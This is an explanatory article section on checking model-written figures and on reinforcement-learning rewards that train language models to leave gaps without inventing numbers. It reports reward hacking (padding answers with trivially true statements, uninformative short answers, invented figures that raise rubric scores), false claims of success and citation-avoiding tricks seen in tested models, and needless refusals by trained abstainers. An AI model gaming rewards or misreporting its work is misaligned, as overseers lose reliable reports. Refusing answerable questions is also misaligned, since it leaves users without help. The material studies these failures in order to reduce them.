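Suppose a draft contains 1,000 figures and 2% of them are wrong. If the verifier flags 90% of the wrong figures and 5% of the correct ones, it will flag 18 of the 20 wrong figures and 49 of the 980 correct ones. A person then has 67 figures to review, of which 18 (27%) are wrong, and the verifier misses the other two wrong figures.

The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the result. The last row uses the error rates of the repair study's verifier, which caught 86% of unsupported claims and flagged 27% of the others.

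| Case | Figures flagged | Truly wrong | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 67 | 18 (27%) | 2 |
| Verifier catches 95% | 68 | 19 (28%) | 1 |
| False alarms fall to 1% | 28 | 18 (65%) | 2 |
| 10% of figures are wrong | 135 | 90 (67%) | 10 |
| Verifier from the repair study | 283 | 17 (6%) | 3 |

Most figures in a decent draft are correct, so the amount of checking work depends largely on the number of false alarms. As drafts improve, a smaller share of warnings are right. For example, VeriFin rejected 40 of GPT-5.5's 600 answers on XBRLFiling, but only three of the 40 were wrong.

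Deleting every figure the verifier flags would therefore be a poor policy. In the starting case, it would remove 49 correct figures to get rid of 18 wrong ones. At two minutes each, reviewing the 67 flagged figures takes a little over two hours, while checking all 1,000 in the draft takes more than 33.

A person should usually check the flagged figures first, since each has a 27% chance of being wrong, compared with about 0.2% (2 in 933) for an unflagged one. An unflagged figure should come before a typical flagged one only if an error in it would do at least 125 times as much harm. That might be true of a drug dose or the headline revenue in a results announcement, so a person should check figures like these even when they aren't flagged. Among the flagged figures, it makes sense to start with those used in other calculations, because one correction may fix several numbers.

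A test with planted errors is a much better way to estimate whether the verifier catches 90% of errors. Checking a few unflagged figures afterwards won't show this, because with two errors left among 933 figures, a random sample of 100 would contain at least one of them only about 20% of the time.

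## How to train a model to leave a gap

Developers can use a verifier to train a model as well as to check its finished drafts. In training, the verifier's verdict serves as the reward for reinforcement learning, which strengthens any behavior that increases the reward, whether or not it makes the answers more faithful.

### From a verdict to a reward

Most recent methods use an algorithm called GRPO or a close relative of it. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, a checker scores each one, and software compares each score with the rest of the group:

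advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose two of eight answers pass with a score of 1 and six fail with 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the advantage is +1.73 for each pass and −0.58 for each failure. These values don't indicate why an answer passed, so if one passed because it left out a margin it would have had to invent and the other because it was too vague to be wrong, training reinforces both behaviors.

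The choice of score therefore matters a lot. Suppose a model's summary of the made-up company contains three supported claims (1, 2 and 4). The table shows how three rewards would score the summary after different additions. The empty statements in the table are true but useless, such as "the company has a European division".

| Reward | No addition | Invented 11.3% margin | Invented margin and three empty statements |
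|---|---|---|---|
| Share of claims the source supports | 1 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 1 if the source supports every claim, otherwise 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 if the source contradicts no claim, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the first reward, a model can recover some of the marks it lost for the invented margin by padding its answer. This is reward hacking, raising the score without doing what the score is supposed to measure. With the second reward, a model does better by writing less. If each claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, an answer with 30 claims passes 21% of the time and one with 14 claims passes 49% of the time. The third reward doesn't penalize the invented margin, because the passage gives no margin to contradict it.

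### One verdict for the whole answer

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) tested a reward of the third kind, the binary retrieval-augmented reward, in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*. They took prompts from real chatbot conversations and saved up to ten web pages about each. The model they trained, Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-4B, answered without seeing the pages. A keyword search then picked the eight passages closest to the answer, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, compared them with the whole answer. An answer scored 0 if the larger model found any contradiction and 1 otherwise, so "I don't know" scored 1.

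They compared this reward with four other kinds of training. In one, the model imitated the most accurate of its own answers. In another, called direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learned to prefer the more accurate of two answers of similar length. The other two used reinforcement learning, one with a model judge's rating of overall quality as the reward and the other with VeriScore, the share of claims that the evidence supports.

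| Training of Qwen3-8B | Unsupported claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | Average of ten skill tests | Chat quality (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 61.6 | 54.7 |
| Imitation | 60.9% | 60.2% | 61.2 | 55.7 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 61.2 | 53.0 |
| Quality rating | 65.4% | 58.4% | 60.6 | 55.0 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 59.6 | 42.2 |
| Binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 62.2 | 53.9 |

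The binary reward cut unsupported claims by about 39% and wrong short answers by more than half. The smaller model improved by similar amounts. (The paper's abstract gives "44.4% and 21.7% fewer incorrect answers" on the two sets of short questions, but these are percentage points. The relative falls are 62% and 43%.)

The quality rating made long answers less accurate. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's rating by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale, so the reward did little to discourage such errors. VeriScore reduced errors in long answers almost as much as the binary reward, but the model learned to write trivially true general statements, and chat quality fell sharply. Chen and colleagues also tried turning VeriScore into a pass or fail, scoring the share of claims without a contradiction, and rating the whole answer's accuracy from 0 to 10. All three left more room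 for reward hacking than the binary reward, which suggests that judging the whole answer at once and giving no partial credit both help.

The answers became shorter. Biographies went from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all of the net reduction was in false claims. In the chat test, the shorter answers won about as often as the original model's (59.3% against 59.4%).

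The model also lost few correct answers on short questions. On PopQA, a set of questions about people and things of varying fame, it abstained 55% of the time after training. The published rates imply that for every 100 questions, it gave about 44 fewer wrong answers and only two or three fewer correct ones. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, it gave about 22 fewer wrong answers and five fewer correct ones. When the researchers made it guess, it was as accurate as before, so the training hadn't erased the facts.

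These results depended on a second term in the training formula, the KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its original behaviour. In one experiment with a weak penalty, the model learned to earn the reward with very short, uninformative answers. A penalty three times as strong prevented this. The researchers also stopped training if any skill score fell by more than 10%, which helped keep those scores stable.

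The study is weaker evidence about writing from sources because the model answered from memory. It learned to leave out facts it was unsure of, which is different from noticing that a document lacks a figure. The checker also passes anything the evidence doesn't contradict, so it would miss the made-up company's 11.3% margin.

The final evaluation was stricter because it required support for each claim, and the trained model still did much better. This is probably because a false detail about a well-documented subject often contradicts at least one of ten web pages. A four-sentence passage would contradict far fewer false details. The lenient rule makes sense when a search might miss the page that supports a true claim, but a developer who trains a model on a fixed set of sources can count every unsupported figure as an error.

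### Rewards for citations and complete reports

Deep research reports are harder to score with one verdict, since nearly every long report contains some error and most would get 0. Zhu and colleagues instead trained their research agent, DeepRubric-8B, with a weighted sum:

reward = 0.5 × rubric + 0.2 × format + 0.2 × citations + 0.1 × searches

The rubric lists about seven things the report should contain or work out, and a model judge scores each from 0 to 4. A model writes the rubric by splitting a topic into smaller questions, finding documents for each, and deriving both the research question and the rubric from that material. The search score reaches its maximum after six tool calls. The citation score is based 60% on how well sources support the claims and 40% on form, including whether the report has at least six valid citations spread through the text.

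Support for claims therefore determines only 12% of the total reward. In a report with 40 claims, one invented figure without a citation would lower the reward by about 0.003. If the figure made a comparison look more complete and raised one of seven equally weighted rubric scores by a point, it would add about 0.018, six times as much as it lost. The penalty is even smaller if the figure has a citation to a related page, because a claim with partial support keeps two-thirds of its marks. The judge is given evidence for the factual items in the rubric, which should catch some false figures, but 42% of the items test reasoning and come without evidence.

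Even so, citations improved a great deal. The table gives scores on ScholarQA-CS2.

| Model | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with search, untrained | 53.7% | 40.3% |
| DeepRubric-8B after imitating 200 examples | 83.9% | 61.4% |
| DeepRubric-8B after reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 72.2% |
| DR Tulu-8B, a similar agent | 88.6% | 73.7% |

Most of the gain came from imitating 200 examples by GPT-5.1 before reinforcement learning, which added another 8 points of precision and 11 of recall. Reinforcement learning took about 750 GPU hours, compared with 9,700 for DR Tulu, whose rubrics start from the question instead of the evidence. The ablations changed the rubrics but not the mix of rewards, so they can't show how much the citation score contributed.

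Zhu and colleagues also tested whether a judge using their rubrics would detect errors. They replaced three to five facts in each of 750 reports with plausible but wrong ones, such as a different year. With their rubrics, the judge failed to score the original above the altered copy in 6.1% of cases, compared with 13.2% with rubrics that a model wrote from the question and search results.

That is a clear improvement, but several errors are easier to notice than one. If each report had four errors and the judge noticed each independently, a miss rate of 6.1% would mean it noticed each one only about half the time. The test also replaced facts that were already in the report, and an extra figure that no rubric item asks about could be harder to catch.

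### Training on passages that lack the answer

To reward a model directly for leaving a gap, a developer needs questions whose sources don't contain the answer. According to *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), most leading search agents still learn from right-or-wrong scoring, which rewards guessing instead.

In *GRACE*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built the missing cases from existing questions. They ran several search methods on each question and divided the results in half. In one half, they made sure the supporting passage was present. In the other, they replaced it with a related passage that didn't contain the answer. The model then had to either quote its evidence and answer, or declare the evidence insufficient. If it declared the evidence insufficient, it could still guess from memory, but the guess earned no reward.

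| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| Wrong format | 0 |
| Right format, wrong decision about the evidence | 0.5 |
| Correctly declares the evidence insufficient | 1.5 |
| Correctly decides to answer | 1.5 + score for the quotation and answer |

These numbers determine how cautious the model should be. Let u be the probability that the evidence is missing and c the expected score for the quotation and answer when it is present. Declaring a gap earns 0.5 + u on average, and answering earns 0.5 + (1 − u)(1 + c), so declaring a gap is better only if u is above (1 + c) / (2 + c). If c is 1, the model does better by answering until it is 67% sure that the evidence is missing, which is far too bold for a financial report. To lower the threshold to 20%, a correctly declared gap would have to earn 8 points instead of 1 on top of the format score.

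The researchers tested the method on questions about scientific papers (QASPER) and questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia (HotpotQA). All versions in the table start from Qwen3-4B. ARENA is an earlier method that doesn't reward the model for recognising missing evidence, and TrustAlign trains the model to prefer responses that rely on the documents.

| Training | Papers: correct if answerable | Papers: gaps recognised | Wikipedia: correct if answerable | Wikipedia: gaps recognised |
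|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.8% | 42.2% | 89.5% | 60.8% |
| Imitation | 62.3% | 67.3% | 84.1% | 44.1% |
| ARENA | 73.5% | 20.7% | 90.5% | 38.7% |
| TrustAlign | 36.8% | 61.0% | 11.5% | 96.6% |
| GRACE | 74.3% | 74.9% | 91.6% | 66.2% |

GRACE gave the best balance between recognising gaps and answering correctly. On the 1,451 questions about papers, the model trained with GRACE recognised 82 more gaps than the untrained model but gave 55 fewer correct answers. The model trained with TrustAlign recognised 47 more gaps but gave 504 fewer correct answers. ARENA made the model worse at recognising gaps on both sets of questions.

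The results also depend on the starting model. Llama 3.1 8B was too cautious before training. It recognised 89% of the gaps in the Wikipedia questions but answered only 27% of the answerable ones correctly. After GRACE, it was not cautious enough, answering 89% of the answerable questions correctly but recognising only 45% of the gaps. Zhao and colleagues ran each experiment once, so small differences in the table could be due to chance.

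A model may identify a gap and still add a guess from memory. A system that writes grounded reports should delete these guesses, which is easy because the required format separates them from answers based on evidence.

### What OpenAI has measured

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) describes a test that removed every image from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers, leaving the models with no source. The older model o3 still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5.

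OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company trained GPT-5 on tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Some tasks had disabled search tools, and others were missing important content, such as an image. The missing-image test therefore closely resembles the training. The table shows how often each model failed that test and three others.

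| Test | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chart questions without the chart | 87% | 9% |
| Browsing tasks with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Coding tasks chosen to prompt false claims of success | 47% | 17% |
| Unanswerable or badly posed questions (AbstentionBench) | 56% | 47% |

The improvement was smallest on AbstentionBench, a public benchmark that doesn't closely match any of the training tasks OpenAI describes. GPT-5 still answered nearly half of the questions on which it should have abstained. Learning to report a missing image seems to have helped only a little with subtler gaps, and a passage that mentions margins without giving a figure is closer to a subtle gap than to a missing image.

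Models also differed in how often they abstained when answering from memory. On SimpleQA without web access, GPT-5 answered 55% of the questions correctly and 40% wrongly, so it abstained on only 5%. The smaller GPT-5 thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on about half. Its predecessor, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly. GPT-5 thinking-mini therefore gave 49 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than o4-mini and only two fewer correct ones, though the two models differ in more than their training to abstain.

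OpenAI has kept testing for this problem. The system card for *GPT-5.4 Thinking* repeats the deception tests from the GPT-5 card and adds one called "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", a behaviour the company had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) includes a task that needs a search tool that isn't available. At the highest reasoning setting, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed to mention the missing tool ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. The ratio alone doesn't show that the newer model is reliable, because a tenfold fall could be from 50% to 5% or from 1% to 0.1%.

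GPT-6 Astra also made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol in conversations where users had reported a factual mistake by an earlier model. OpenAI ran these tests itself. In Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy say the card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

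### Needless refusals and blind spots

Training a model to abstain can make it refuse questions it could have answered. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark for RAG systems, compares three models trained to abstain with the models they started from. All three abstained correctly more often, but they also attempted fewer answerable questions. One of them, *Abstain-R1* (2026), learned to decline and then name the missing information, which would suit a report with gaps. It scored 44.9% on the benchmark, while the model it started from scored 49.1%.

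Part of the change in that model came from its prompt, since the untrained model also became more cautious when the researchers gave it the same prompt template. Anyone evaluating such a model should therefore test the original with the same instructions, because a better prompt might provide much of the benefit without training. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the trained models, because DeclineCraft also accepts correct answers from memory. TrustAlign teaches models to avoid such answers, and Abstain-R1 trained without any documents.

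Errors that the checker misses are harder to notice. Suppose a model writes 100 unsupported figures and the checker catches 80. If training removes exactly those 80, the checker will flag nothing, though 20 unsupported figures remain. Training may also make the figures that the checker misses more common. The final test therefore needs a different checker, and preferably some human verdicts. Chen and colleagues used Qwen3-32B as the checker during training, then GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini to evaluate long answers.

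None of these studies reports a separate rate for fabricated figures. They count claims, answers, citations or whole responses, so a model could improve on all these measures and still invent margins. Li and Liu used passages without amounts to show the harm from financial fine-tuning. Those passages would make a good test, because a developer could count the currency amounts in the summaries before and after training. The test should also include passages that contain amounts, to check that the model hasn't learned to leave out supported figures.
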